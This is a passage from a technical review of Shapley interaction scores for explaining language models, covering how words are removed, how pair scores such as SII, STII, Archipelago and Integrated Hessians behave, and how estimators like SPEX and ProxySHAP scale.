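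Janzing and colleagues give the example f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, with inputs that are 0 or 1 and always equal. When both are 1, the observational Shapley value of x₂ is 1/4, though f does not depend on x₂. The interventional value is 0. Their numbers also give a pair difference of 1 − 1 − 1 + 1/2 = −1/2, so x₁ appears to interact with an input that has no effect. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) likewise rejects the observational (conditional) approach whenever features are correlated.

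Their experiments add less than the example. Janzing and colleagues compared both kinds of Shapley value with the true contributions in linear models, which they defined as each coefficient times the input's distance from its mean. The interventional values came closer. But Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) note in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that this product is exactly the interventional Shapley value of a linear model. Janzing and colleagues therefore assumed the answer to the question in dispute, and the errors they found for the interventional method can only be estimation errors.

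### Arguments for keeping inputs natural

Frye and colleagues object that an interventional baseline combines pieces of unrelated data. The model was never trained on such inputs. Neural networks often behave erratically outside their training data, and averaging erratic outputs does not produce a controlled study.

They tested this on a problem with a known answer. Each of 10,000 artificial data points had 20 features. In 99% of the points, all the features were noisy copies of one hidden value, and in the other 1%, the first five features followed the opposite value. A detector found these outliers with 100% accuracy. A correct explanation of an outlier should give its five largest Shapley values to the first five features. The interventional explanation failed this test for a quarter of the outliers when there was very little noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level. The observational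 explanation failed far less often. Splicing caused the interventional failures because it broke the correlations between the features and so created new outliers.

This result raises a concern about tests on English. A classifier of acceptable sentences is a kind of outlier detector, and a sentence with half its words replaced at random is nearly always unacceptable. Most coalitions would therefore get similarly low scores whatever words they contain, and the interactions would depend on the few coalitions that happen to leave an acceptable sentence.

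Frye and colleagues also trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, then fine-tuned a second version to suppress its dependence on sex. The two networks agreed on 98.5% of the data. The interventional Shapley value for sex fell to zero in the second network, while the observational values were similar for both. Frye and colleagues take this as evidence that interventional values can conceal bias. Janzing and colleagues' reasoning suggests another reading, that the second network no longer responds to that input and gets the same information from other inputs. Both readings are accurate, since the first concerns bias in the predictions and the second concerns which inputs the network uses.

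Chen and colleagues choose between interventional and observational Shapley values according to what the explanation is for. In one experiment, they trained a model to predict loan defaults and changed the applicants' features to the average value one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking, because observational values also credit features that the model ignores but that correlate with ones it uses. Interventional values therefore suit a loan applicant, who needs an explanation that is true to the model. In a second experiment, they simulated a response to a cancer drug that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the observational ranking recovered more of those 40. Observational values are thus more useful to a biologist who wants to learn about the data rather than a particular model.

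By that standard, someone who wants to know whether a language model composes words along grammatical links should break the correlations. Static baselines also do this, since a padding token does not depend on the words around it. But they share the weakness that Frye and colleagues describe, perhaps in a worse form than random words do, because a padding token is not a word at all. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious problems with both observational values, which require a further model of how the features are related, and interventional values, which require unnatural inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the value function as often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based work and urges every paper to state which one it computes.

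### How language models respond to damaged text

*Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example of how unnatural inputs may affect a sentiment model. The model assigned "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 0.979 probability of being positive. The probability fell to 0.890 when a padding token replaced the second comma, but only to 0.977 when the word "a" replaced it, even though the resulting sentence is ungrammatical. A comma carries almost no sentiment, so most of the drop to 0.890 probably came from the padding token.

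Kim and colleagues proposed to average over the words that might have stood in the gap:

p(y | x without word i) = Σ p(y | x with w at i) × p(w | the other words)

where w runs over the vocabulary and BERT supplies the second probability. This is an observational baseline. For two missing words, BERT first predicts one with both positions masked, then the other given the first. Kim and colleagues compared the method with replacement by zeros. Over 500 explanations, the average score of words that human annotators had labelled neutral was 0.053, against 0.175 with zeros.

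They also replaced the highest-scoring words step by step and measured how quickly the prediction degraded. Their method did slightly better than a baseline of zeros, with an area under the curve of 0.497 against 0.528 (lower is better). But they used BERT's suggestions as the replacements here too, which gave their method an advantage. They stopped after replacing 20% of the tokens because BERT's training masks only part of each sentence and its predictions get worse when more is missing. Shapley indices need coalitions with nearly every word removed, so the observational baseline is least reliable for the small coalitions that STII weights most heavily.

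In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) found nearly the opposite ranking. They trained two masked language models, BERT and the later RoBERTa, on film reviews and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random, using five methods, and measured the remaining accuracy. Accuracy was highest with mask tokens and with an attention mask, which stops the rest of the network from using the removed positions. The better of these two led the third-best method by at most 1.6 to 5.5 points, depending on the model and task, and other methods did much worse. On film reviews, zero embeddings lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.5 points more than mask tokens did. Averaging over plausible words, as Kim and colleagues recommend, was regularly more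 than 10 points worse than the best method.

Hase and colleagues treat lost accuracy as a sign that the input is unnatural to the model. That works for zeros and padding, but it seems to penalize plausible replacements unfairly. If BERT fills the gap in "a ___ film" with "terrible", the result is natural, and the model should change its answer. The two studies may conflict less than their rankings suggest, since a replacement can be natural without being neutral. A Shapley score needs a baseline that is both natural and neutral.

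Hase and colleagues also argue that a model's output on an unnatural input depends largely on its random starting weights and training settings. Suppose someone trains BERT to label single words as positive or negative, then removes a word by replacing it with a mask token. The value v(none) is then the output for a lone mask token, which never occurred in this training. The starting weights and training settings therefore affect every score through v(none), although people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data.

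Their remedy is to add damaged copies of the sentences to the training set. This improved accuracy on damaged text by up to 22.9 points, nearly eliminated the differences between removal methods, and lowered accuracy on intact text by only 0.7 points. The remedy is sensible for building a classifier, but it doesn't suit a study of what GPT-2 learned about English, because the retrained model is no longer the one being studied.

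### When the damage itself looks like an interaction

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, study the same problem in a newer model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave it medical exam questions with up to 90% of the words replaced by a placeholder. They define missingness bias as the gap between how often a model chooses each answer on inputs with parts missing and on intact ones. In their experience, this bias depends strongly on the fraction of the input that is missing.

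Pair scores cancel some of this bias. Suppose the replacements shift the output by an amount g(m) that depends only on the number m of words replaced. A pair difference in a context with m other words missing then changes by

g(m) − 2g(m + 1) + g(m + 2)

If each replaced word lowers the output by the same amount, the pair scores don't change. But if the first replacement lowers the output by 1 and further ones have no effect, every pair gains 0 + 2 − 1 = 1 in the context where all other words are present. In a 14-word sentence, SII gives that context 7.7% of the weight, so each pair's score rises by 0.077. This preserves the order of the signed scores but can change the order of their absolute values. For example, scores of −0.10 and 0.05 would become −0.023 and 0.127, making the weaker pair the stronger one. The effect of real replacements also depends on which words are replaced, so it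 can distort the signed order too.

Sridhar and colleagues correct the bias without retraining the model. They multiply its logits by a matrix W, add a vector b, and fit both so that the corrected answer on an input with missing words matches the original answer on the intact input. This consistently reduced the bias in their tests. A single correction would help less with pair scores, because b cancels out of the pair difference. If W only rescales each logit separately, every pair's score for a given answer changes by the same factor, so the ranking of pairs doesn't change. Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each fraction of missing words, which could remove the kind of false interaction that g(m) creates. A full matrix is practical for a handful of exam answers, but it would have 2.5 billion entries for next-token prediction with a vocabulary of 50,000.

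### Substitutes in current language models

Recent work on large language models has not settled on one way to remove a word. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) replaces question tokens with padding, *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) tests methods that replace whole sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, and *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) blocks attention to the removed tokens. The choice also matters for recovering structure, since Jumelet and Zuidema got their best results on brackets and on English with different baselines.

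Removing a word is difficult in an autoregressive model because the model has no token that means "no information here". Padding and zero embeddings are inputs that it never learned to treat as missing information. A diffusion language model learns to treat its mask token this way because it is trained to fill in masked tokens at any position, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the mask token of such a model as the baseline.

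An autoregressive model can, however, supply its own observational baseline. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, score a prompt token by

A = log( Pr(response | prompt) / Pr(response | prompt with that token unknown) )

The model predicts only from left to right, so finding the probability of a word in the middle of a prompt, given the words on both sides, requires Bayes' rule. Each candidate word gets a weight proportional to its probability given the preceding words, multiplied by the probability of the rest of the prompt with that candidate in place. The denominator is the average probability of the response under these weights.

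This removes one source of confusion, because the correlations are learned by the model under study rather than by a second model such as BERT. They can still produce an interaction between words whose effects on the response are additive, as in the a + b example. Shilpika and colleagues make no claim about how a model reaches its output, and say their method concerns only the distribution of text.

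## Other pair scores: joint ablation, Archipelago, second derivatives and directed scores

An exact Shapley index needs the model's output for every coalition, and most coalitions are badly damaged sentences. Other pair scores use only a few coalitions, or take derivatives instead of removing words. Jumelet and Zuidema tested several of them against SII and STII. Some of these scores measure something other than interaction.

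### Joint ablation

The simplest method removes both words at once and records the change in the output:

joint(i, j) = v(all) − v(all without i and j)

Jumelet and Zuidema call this Group Ablation. A 14-word sentence takes 92 runs of the model, one for the full sentence and one for each pair. Each of the 91 damaged inputs is missing only two words, so it stays fairly close to normal text.

In the toy model, removing "not" and "very" leaves "good", whose output is 4, so the score is −1 − 4 = −5. Removing "not" and "good" gives −1 − 0 = −1, and so does removing "very" and "good". "Not" and "very" therefore have the largest score in magnitude, although their interaction is the weakest of the three pairs under all three Shapley indices.

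This happens because joint ablation doesn't subtract the effects of single words. Let c(i) be the contribution of word i to the full sentence, v(all) − v(all without i). Then

joint(i, j) = c(i) + c(j) − Δij(all other words)

For "not" and "very", the contributions are −7 and 1 and the pair difference is −1, so the score is −5. Nearly all of it comes from "not". For "not" and "good", the contributions are −7 and −1 and the pair difference is −7, so the score is −1. The strong interaction brings this score closer to zero. Model A has no interactions but still gets joint ablation scores of −2.67, −1.67 and 2.33.

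Ranking each word's partners separately, as Jumelet and Zuidema do, removes part of the problem. The term c(very) is the same for every possible partner of "very", so it doesn't affect their order. But the partner's own contribution still counts, so a word with a large effect tends to rank high as a partner for every other word. In English, that word may well be the main verb, which is also the parent of many other words. Joint ablation could then match a dependency tree reasonably well without detecting any interaction.

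### Archipelago

Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, separate two questions that the Shapley indices answer with one number: whether words interact, and what they contribute as a group. Their method, Archipelago, first scores every pair for interaction:

detect(i, j) = ½ ( Δij(none)² + Δij(all other words)² )

It then joins overlapping pairs into groups and gives each group G the score

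attribute(G) = v(G) − v(none)

The first formula uses the pair difference in only two contexts, the empty and the full. It squares the differences before averaging them, so opposite signs can't cancel. For example, the detection score is 1 in the three-way majority vote, where SII is zero. The second formula is the reverse of joint ablation, since it keeps a group and removes everything else.

| | SII | Joint ablation | Archipelago, detection | Archipelago, attribution |
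|---|---|---|---|---|
| not–good | −6.5 | −1 | 42.5 | −2 |
| very–good | 1.5 | −1 | 2.5 | 6 |
| not–very | −0.5 | −5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Detection ranks the toy pairs in the same order as the absolute SII scores. Attribution ranks the pair "very" and "good" first because "very good" is strong praise, and "good" alone contributes 4 of the pair's 6 points.

With three words, a pair has only these two contexts, but with 14 words it has 4,096. Tsang and colleagues justify leaving out the rest by assuming that original words and baseline tokens don't combine to produce effects among more than three inputs, since a meaningless token such as "_" shouldn't interact with "terrible" or "awful". This assumption is risky because language models do react to placeholders. Detection would also miss a pair that interacts only when a third word is present and a fourth is absent.

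Tsang and colleagues checked the assumption on a BERT sentiment model by adding randomly chosen contexts to the average. Adding the second fixed context to the first changed the list of top pairs a good deal, but adding a third, random context changed it much less. This is weak support for the assumption, because a third context has only a third of the weight in the new average and would change the list less anyway.

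They also used artificial functions of 40 features with known interactions. One function contained a term that equals 1 when 20 particular features all have their original values and −1 otherwise. Archipelago ranked every interacting pair above every other pair, for a score of 1.0, while SII and STII scored 0.50, no better than chance. SII and STII probably failed because of how they were estimated. Forty features have more than a trillion coalitions, and a small sample can easily miss the few in which the effect shows up. Exact SII would also rank the pairs perfectly, since it would give each pair inside a 20-feature effect 1/19 of that effect and give zero to pairs outside all the effects. Tsang and colleagues instead explain that the other methods were not designed for such interactions.

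Tsang and colleagues also compared attributions with human judgments, using film reviews in which people had rated the sentiment of individual phrases on a five-point scale. They correlated these ratings with the top and bottom 10% of each method's scores for BERT.

| Method | Correlation with phrase labels |
|---|---|
| Archipelago, attribution | 0.836 |
| Joint ablation | 0.639 |
| STII | 0.286 |
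| Integrated Hessians | 0.128 |
| SII | −0.018 |

The labels record how positive a phrase is, so the test favours methods that return phrase sentiment. An interaction index does poorly because two negative words, such as "bad" and "awful", can have a positive interaction, as with "headache" and "instead" earlier. Tsang and colleagues conclude that non-additivity can detect interactions but is not interpretable as an attribution. That is reasonable for explaining sentiment, but it doesn't count against using SII to look for grammar, because the hypothesis there is about non-additivity.

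The grouping step suits syntax even less. If two pairs share a word, Archipelago merges them, so "not" with "good" and "very" with "good" become one group of three. Every word in a dependency tree is connected to the rest, so a model that followed the tree perfectly would yield one group containing the whole sentence. In practice, the user limits the number of pairs or groups. Tsang and colleagues built their groups for film reviews from the three strongest pairs, and *H-Sets* (2026), a paper on interactions in image classifiers, fixes the number of Archipelago's groups at five. The pairwise detection scores are more useful than the groups for comparison with a parse.

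### Second derivatives

All the scores so far replace whole words. Second derivatives instead describe the effect of very small changes to the inputs. The second derivative ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ measures how the model's sensitivity to input i changes as input j changes, and the table of all these derivatives is called the Hessian. Tsang and colleagues show that a pair difference, divided by the sizes of the two changes, approaches the second derivative as the changes shrink.

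The Hessian needs no baseline, so there is no need to choose a replacement for a missing word. For the product f = a·b, the second derivative is 1 everywhere, whereas the pair difference was 1, 4 or 0 depending on the baseline. However, the Hessian only describes how the model behaves close to one input. If the model is already certain of its answer, small changes barely affect the output and the interactions seem to disappear, which Jumelet and Zuidema call saturation.

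Some networks have no useful second derivatives. The common ReLU function, for example, returns its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), with both inputs at 1 and both baselines at −1, the pair difference is 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2. But f consists of two linear pieces, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except where the pieces meet. BERT and GPT-2 use a smooth variant of ReLU, so the method can be applied to them.

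A token of text enters the network as a list of numbers. The smallest GPT-2 uses 768 of them, so each pair of tokens has almost 590,000 second derivatives. The researcher has to choose how to combine these into one score, which word removal doesn't require.

### Integrated Hessians and leakage

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee proposed Integrated Hessians in 2020 to deal with saturation. It builds on integrated gradients, a feature attribution method that moves the input in a straight line from a baseline b to the real input x and adds up the slopes on the way:

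IG(i) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫ ∂f/∂xᵢ dα, taken at b + α(x − b) for α from 0 to 1

Integrated Hessians applies Integrated Gradients twice. The first pass gives the contribution of input i, and the second gives the contribution of input j to that contribution. The method again requires a baseline, and the points between the baseline and a word's embedding correspond to no token in the vocabulary.

The second pass also causes an error that Baniecki and colleagues call leakage: part of an interaction ends up in the scores of single inputs. Their example is

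f = x₁ + x₁·x₂²

with a baseline of zero. Let x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, so that the output is 1 + 9 = 10. The input x₁ contributes 1 by itself, x₂ contributes nothing by itself because the function is zero whenever x₁ is, and the interaction is 9.

Integrated gradients gives x₁ a contribution of 1 + 3 = 4 and x₂ a contribution of 6. Applying the method again splits the 4 into 2 for x₁ itself and 2 for the influence of x₂, and splits the 6 into 4 for x₂ itself and 2 for the influence of x₁. The pair therefore receives 2 + 2 = 4 of the 9 points of interaction. Of the other five points, one is assigned to x₁ alone and four to x₂ alone, although x₂ has no effect of its own. STII gives the correct values of 1 for x₁, 0 for x₂ and 9 for the pair.

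Baniecki and colleagues attribute the error to the second pass varying both inputs together, including the one whose contribution it is supposed to explain. Applying the Shapley value twice also causes leakage, and leaves 4.5 points for the pair. They also saw leakage in a one-layer transformer with 760 parameters, trained to add and subtract small integers. Integrated Hessians gave the minus sign an effect of its own, though it should have an effect only in combination with the number that follows.

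Leakage can affect a comparison with syntax because the fraction a pair loses depends on the form of the interaction. With a zero baseline, the pair keeps 50% of x₁·x₂, about 44% of x₁·x₂², and 18% of x₁·x₂⁹. Two pairs with equally strong interactions can therefore get quite different scores, so leakage may change which pair ranks first.

### Which word is the head?

A dependency link runs from a head to its dependent. The pair difference doesn't change if i and j swap places, so SII, STII and the faithful index give one undirected score per pair. Joint ablation, Archipelago and the Hessian also give undirected scores. At best, these methods can recover which words a tree connects, but not which word in each pair is the head.

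Baniecki and colleagues try to add direction with what they call the Metagame. They start from any feature attribution method and ask how much word j changes the attribution of word i. Word i always stays in the input, the other words are the players, and the value of a coalition S is the attribution that i receives when only i and the words in S are present. The directed score from j to i is the Shapley value of j in this new game:

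score(j → i) = Σ ( |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ) × ( φᵢ(S with i and j) − φᵢ(S with i) )

where φᵢ is the attribution of i and S runs over all coalitions without i and j. Keeping i in place prevents the leakage that occurs in Integrated Hessians. The attribution of i when it is alone counts as its own effect, and that effect plus the incoming scores adds up to its ordinary attribution.

In the toy model, with the Shapley value as the attribution method, "good" receives 4 alone, 1 with "not", 5 with "very", and 1.67 in the full phrase. Adding "not" therefore lowers the attribution of "good" by 3 without "very" and by 3.33 with it. The score from "not" to "good" is the average of these two changes, −3.17. The score from "very" to "good" is likewise 0.83.

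In the other direction, "not" receives 0 when it is alone, −3 with "good", 0 with "very" and −3.33 in the full phrase. The score from "good" to "not" is the average of −3 and −3.33, which is also −3.17. The two directions have equal scores in every model because the Shapley value divides each joint effect equally among the words involved. Baniecki and colleagues prove that each score is exactly half of the pair's STII score. This version of the Metagame therefore contains no information about direction that STII lacks.

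Gradient-based attributions can give unequal scores in the two directions. For f = x₁ + x₁·x₂² at the same values, the Metagame with integrated gradients gives 3 from x₂ to x₁ and 6 from x₁ to x₂. The difference comes only from the square. If the network received z = x₂² in place of x₂, the function would be x₁ + x₁·z and both scores would be 4.5, with the output unchanged. The direction therefore depends on how the inputs are encoded, and there is no obvious reason for it to match the direction from head to dependent.

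Masoomi and colleagues proposed another directed score in 2022, which computes Shapley values after setting the model's output to zero whenever the target word is absent. In the same example, it gives 4.5 from x₂ to x₁ and 5 from x₁ to x₂. The difference of 0.5 is half of x₁'s own effect and would remain even if the two words did not interact. Using this score to decide which word is the head would therefore confuse a word's importance with its grammatical role.

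### A test on Gemma 3

Baniecki and colleagues applied the Metagame to Gemma 3, a family of language models from Google. They used models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, each in a pre-trained version and a version further trained to follow instructions. They computed the underlying attributions with AttnLRP, which sends the output back through the network layer by layer and divides it among the input tokens. They averaged the attributions over up to 100 generated tokens.

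The test set had 21 prompts, each with two to four pairs of tokens that people had marked as interacting. The marked pairs include a negation ("not bad"), food compounds ("olive oil" and "honey butter") and an idiom ("dead giveaway"). The measure was recall, the fraction of marked pairs among the top-ranked scores, at cut-offs of up to 15% of all directed pairs. Baniecki and colleagues found no significant differences between model sizes, but they did find different results for the versions without instruction training, which they attribute to those models' failure to understand some of the prompts.

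For each pair, they kept only the directed score with the larger absolute value, so the test doesn't measure whether the directions are right. They compared the Metagame with the absolute value of the sum of the two tokens' AttnLRP attributions. Attributions with opposite signs cancel in that sum. They chose this baseline to show what single-token scores miss, but it is also a weak one.

A more demanding comparison would use word order alone. A 30-token prompt has 870 directed pairs, of which 58 (less than 7%) join neighbouring tokens. Listing these pairs first would therefore find every marked pair of adjacent tokens well before the 15% cut-off, without using the model.

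The marked pairs are not a syntactic standard either. "Olive" does depend on "oil", but the annotators looked for connotations, negations and the like, and did not mark every subject with its verb or every article with its noun. One of the strongest interactions in the published examples joins "class" and "ify", two pieces of one word. Baniecki and colleagues describe the analysis as illustrative and say that a rigorous comparison would also have to measure faithfulness.

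One of their examples pairs a head with its dependent. In a radiology report, the presence of "embolism" raised the attribution of "pulmonary", while the presence of "pulmonary" lowered the attribution of "embolism". The same pattern across many adjectives and nouns would be evidence that these scores can identify heads, but a single phrase isn't enough to show that.

### Mixing inside the network

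Measures of context mixing, such as Value Zeroing, also give directed scores, but they are computed from a model's internal representations instead of its output. In a transformer, attention adds information from other tokens to each token's representation. Value Zeroing sets token j's value vector to zero within a layer and measures how much the representation of token i changes. A large change means that i's representation depends on j, but not that the two interact. If a layer simply adds information from "very" to the representation of "good", the mixing score is high even when every pair difference in the output is zero. Later layers may also make no use of the information an earlier layer mixed in. In an autoregressive model, information can flow only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the direction of mixing is partly fixed in advance, regardless of which token is the head.

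## Computing cost and approximation error

Exact scores for a sentence of n tokens take 2^n model runs, one for each coalition of tokens. At a thousand runs per second, a 14-token sentence (16,384 runs) takes 16 seconds, a 20-token sentence (1,048,576 runs) takes 17 minutes, and a 50-token sentence (roughly 10^15 runs) takes about 36,000 years.

All pairs share the same model runs, so scoring 91 pairs requires no more runs than scoring one. An interventional baseline that averages over 100 replacement sentences takes 100 times as many runs, or 1.6 million for 14 tokens. An autoregressive model makes a prediction after every token, so one set of runs covers every position, whereas a masked model needs a new set for each hidden token, which comes to about 10 million runs for 20 tokens.

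The limits of 14 words and 20 tokens restrict what the two studies of English syntax can test. Short sentences contain few relative clauses and few long gaps between subject and verb, where syntactic distance and word order differ most. Truncation also removes links. If a sentence's subject is the tenth token and its verb the twenty-first, a study that stops at 20 tokens can't score that pair.

The computation that exact scores require also limits how well anyone can check an approximation. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) compared estimators on 54 datasets, but computed exact scores by brute force only for inputs with up to 25 parts. For longer inputs, it mostly used artificial value functions or models whose structure makes exact scores easier to compute, such as decision trees. Language models lack such a structure,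 so the error of an estimate for a 50-token sentence mostly has to be inferred.

### Sampling random orderings

Permutation sampling averages over a random selection of orderings instead of all of them. In *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure*, Singhvi and colleagues used a version that Mitchell and colleagues published in 2022, which builds on 2009 work by Castro and colleagues.

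For STII, one random ordering of the tokens gives a sampled difference for every pair. Because pairs share coalitions, an ordering of n tokens takes only n(n + 1)/2 + 1 runs, which is 106 for 14 tokens, 211 for 20 and 1,276 for 50. A hundred orderings of a 50-token sentence therefore take 127,600 runs, while the exact calculation takes about 10^15. For 14 tokens, a hundred orderings take 10,600 runs, which is hardly worthwhile when 16,384 give the exact answer.

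The method makes no assumption about the model, and its estimates are correct on average. If a pair's difference has a standard deviation of σ across orderings, the average over m orderings has a typical error of σ/√m, so halving the error takes four times as many runs.

The number of orderings needed depends on σ, which is large when an effect involves many words. Under STII, a ten-word effect contributes to a given pair only if the other eight words precede that pair, which happens in one ordering out of 45. A sample of 100 orderings contains about two such orderings on average, and about one sample in ten contains none.

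Sampling SII in this way takes more model runs because it needs orderings in which the two words are adjacent. A shuffle of 20 tokens puts only 19 of the 190 pairs next to each other. Getting one sampled difference per pair therefore takes ten shuffles on average and 400 runs, about twice as many as for STII. This may help explain why SII converged more slowly in Tsai and colleagues' tests on film reviews.

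### Using every coalition for every pair

SHAP-IQ, which Fumagalli and colleagues published in 2023, draws random coalitions and uses each one for all pairs. In Thies and colleagues' account, the estimate is

estimate(i, j) = (1/m) Σ ± v(T) × weight(T) / P(T)

where m is the number of sampled coalitions T and P(T) is the probability of drawing T. The weight is the index's weight for the context that remains when i and j are taken out of T. The sign is plus if T contains both words or neither, and minus if it contains exactly one.

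This wastes no runs, but each term contains a whole output rather than a difference between outputs, so the error depends on the size of the outputs even if the interactions are tiny. For example, a model that returns 1 for every input has no interactions. If the researcher draws 1,000 coalitions, choosing a size at random and then a coalition of that size, the formula gives SII scores for this model with a typical error of 0.21 for 14 tokens and 0.35 for 50. Permutation sampling would return exactly zero after a single ordering. Subtracting a constant from the outputs beforehand fixes this case, but not the similar error that arises when individual words affect the output on their own.

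Thies and colleagues proved that the variance bound for pair scores grows linearly with the number of tokens, while the bound for single-word scores grows only logarithmically. Keeping the pair-score bound constant when going from 14 to 50 tokens takes about 3.6 times as many runs. An estimator that works well for Shapley values may therefore work much less well for interactions.

KernelSHAP-IQ (2024) treats the scores as unknowns in a weighted regression and finds the values that best fit the sampled outputs. Single tokens and pairs together give 105 unknowns for 14 tokens, 210 for 20 and 1,275 for 50, and the regression needs more model runs than unknowns to give stable answers. Thies and colleagues call the method accurate but say it needs impractically many samples as the number of terms grows.

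### Assuming that few effects matter

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, made much longer inputs manageable by assuming that only a few combinations of words matter. They wrote the value function as a Fourier series over sets of words:

v(S) = Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| × F(T)

Each set T has a coefficient F(T), which the formula adds when the coalition S contains an even number of T's words and subtracts when it contains an odd number. There are 2^n coefficients, so the formula only helps if most of them are close to zero. Kang and colleagues state that SPEX can fail when they are not.

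To find the large coefficients, SPEX groups coalitions so that each group yields the sum of many coefficients, usually with at most one large one. It then repeats the runs with chosen words switched between present and absent, which reverses the sign of some coefficients. The pattern of reversals identifies the words that belong to the large coefficient, much as an error-correcting code recovers a message from a noisy signal. SPEX then subtracts the coefficients it has found from all the sums and repeats the search.

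The number of runs SPEX needs grows only logarithmically with input length. Kang and colleagues' main setting lists 21,504 runs for 12 to 36 inputs and 43,008 for about 1,000 to 2,000. For up to 14 tokens, 21,504 runs is more than the total number of coalitions, so SPEX saves nothing. For 20 tokens, SPEX takes 2% of the runs needed for exact scores.

They tested the method on 160 film reviews with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and replaced missing words with an unknown-word token. For each review, they used the scores to predict the model's output on 10,000 random coalitions. The table shows the average R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the average output, and negative for worse ones. The additive fit uses only single-word scores.

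| Words in the review | Additive fit | Faithful index, pairs | STII, pairs | SPEX | Coefficients SPEX kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 370 |
| 16–31 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 209 |
| 32–63 | 0.68 | 0.82 | −0.30 | 0.93 | 150 |
| 64–127 | 0.66 | – | – | 0.87 | 118 |
| 128–255 | 0.63 | – | – | 0.82 | 114 |
| 256–511 | 0.62 | – | – | 0.76 | 100 |
| 512–1013 | 0.61 | – | – | 0.73 | 86 |
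| 1024–2047 | 0.59 | – | – | 0.71 | 82 |

STII's low figures may come from its definition rather than from poor estimation. For the shortest reviews, there were at least about as many runs as coalitions, so sampling error probably contributed little to the 0.72. By definition, STII reproduces the model's responses to one-word inputs, which are a poor guide to its responses when half the words are present. For longer reviews, this effect can't be distinguished from estimation error using the table.

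The additive fit predicts most of the variation in every row, so a high R² is weak evidence that a method captures interactions. The share of the remaining variation that SPEX explains is more relevant. For reviews of 16 to 31 words, the additive fit leaves 0.25 of the variation unexplained, and SPEX recovers 0.22 of that, or 88%. The share falls to 62% for reviews of 64 to 127 words and to 29% for the longest reviews. SPEX still runs on a text of 1,000 words, but it misses most of the non-additive behaviour.

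The same Fourier series shows why advances in estimating Shapley values don't automatically carry over to pair scores. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) fits coefficients only for sets with an odd number of words, because Shapley values depend only on those. Kang and colleagues' formulas show that the SII score of a pair depends only on coefficients for sets with an even number of words, so the estimator omits all the coefficients needed to compute it.

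### Fitting decision trees

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) adds a second assumption, that important combinations form a hierarchy. If a set of three words has a large Fourier coefficient, its pairs and single words usually do too. The method runs the model on random coalitions and trains gradient-boosted trees (a sum of many small decision trees) to predict the model's outputs. It then reads the Fourier coefficients off the trees and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full set.

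ProxySPEX needed about a tenth of the runs that SPEX took to reach the same R². Butler and colleagues set the number of runs at 2 to 8 times n log₂ n, which is 4,096 to 16,384 for a review of 256 words. In this range, SPEX matched an additive fit only near the upper end, while ProxySPEX did better than the additive fit and kept improving as the additive fit levelled off.

To support the hierarchy assumption, Butler and colleagues examined 20 examples each from sentiment analysis and image captioning. They removed one word from the set behind each large coefficient and found that the smaller set also had a large coefficient in more than 80% of cases. This is weaker evidence about language than it appears, because the Fourier series creates such hierarchies by itself. Suppose a model returns 1 if "piece" and "cake" are both present and 0 otherwise. The pair and each word alone all have coefficients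 of size 1/4, although neither word has any effect without the other.

A counterexample would be a model in which each of two negations reverses the sentiment, so the output is positive with both negations or neither and negative with just one. Apart from a possible constant, only the pair has a nonzero coefficient. A decision tree that chooses one word at a time gains nothing from splitting on either negation alone, so it may never find the pair. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that their trees did poorly on functions without a hierarchy. In real models, each negation probably also has some effect on its own, which would make the pair easier to find.

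ProxySHAP, which Thies and colleagues proposed in May 2026, also trains trees on sampled outputs, but corrects for their prediction errors. SII is linear, so the score for the model equals the score for the trees plus the score for those errors. ProxySHAP computes the first exactly and estimates the second by applying the SHAP-IQ formula to the errors instead of the original outputs. The errors are smaller than the outputs if the trees fit well.

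Across the paper's tests, which included language models, ProxySHAP had lower error than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, often by orders of magnitude. The paper recommends the correction for inputs with fewer than 30 parts, or when the number of runs is much larger than the number of parts. In a test with 60 to 72 image patches and text tokens, the correction didn't improve the estimates and made the computation about ten times slower. Without the correction, a pair scores exactly zero unless both words occur on the same path through at least one tree.

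### Faster arithmetic for exact scores

Kim and Lee address a different part of the computation, the arithmetic that turns coalition outputs into scores. Their method, TT-FSI, computes the faithful index exactly. It first obtains the Möbius coefficients by processing one input at a time, then adds a correction for larger effects. The correction's weights depend only on how many inputs are in the sets, not on which ones, so the program can keep two running counts instead of comparing every set with every other. The method stores these steps compactly in a tensor train, a chain of small tables that stands in for one huge table.

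TT-FSI took about 6 seconds to compute pair scores for 20 inputs, after 2.5 seconds to compute all 1,048,576 outputs of a small model on tabular data. The outputs alone would take 17 minutes with a language model that runs a thousand times per second. TT-FSI makes no assumption about the model and adds no sampling error, but it needs the model's output for every coalition of inputs, and Kim and Lee put its practical limit at about 25 inputs. They write that all competing methods fail at 20 inputs, but their appendix includes a simpler exact algorithm that handles 20 on a graphics processor in about the same time as TT-FSI.

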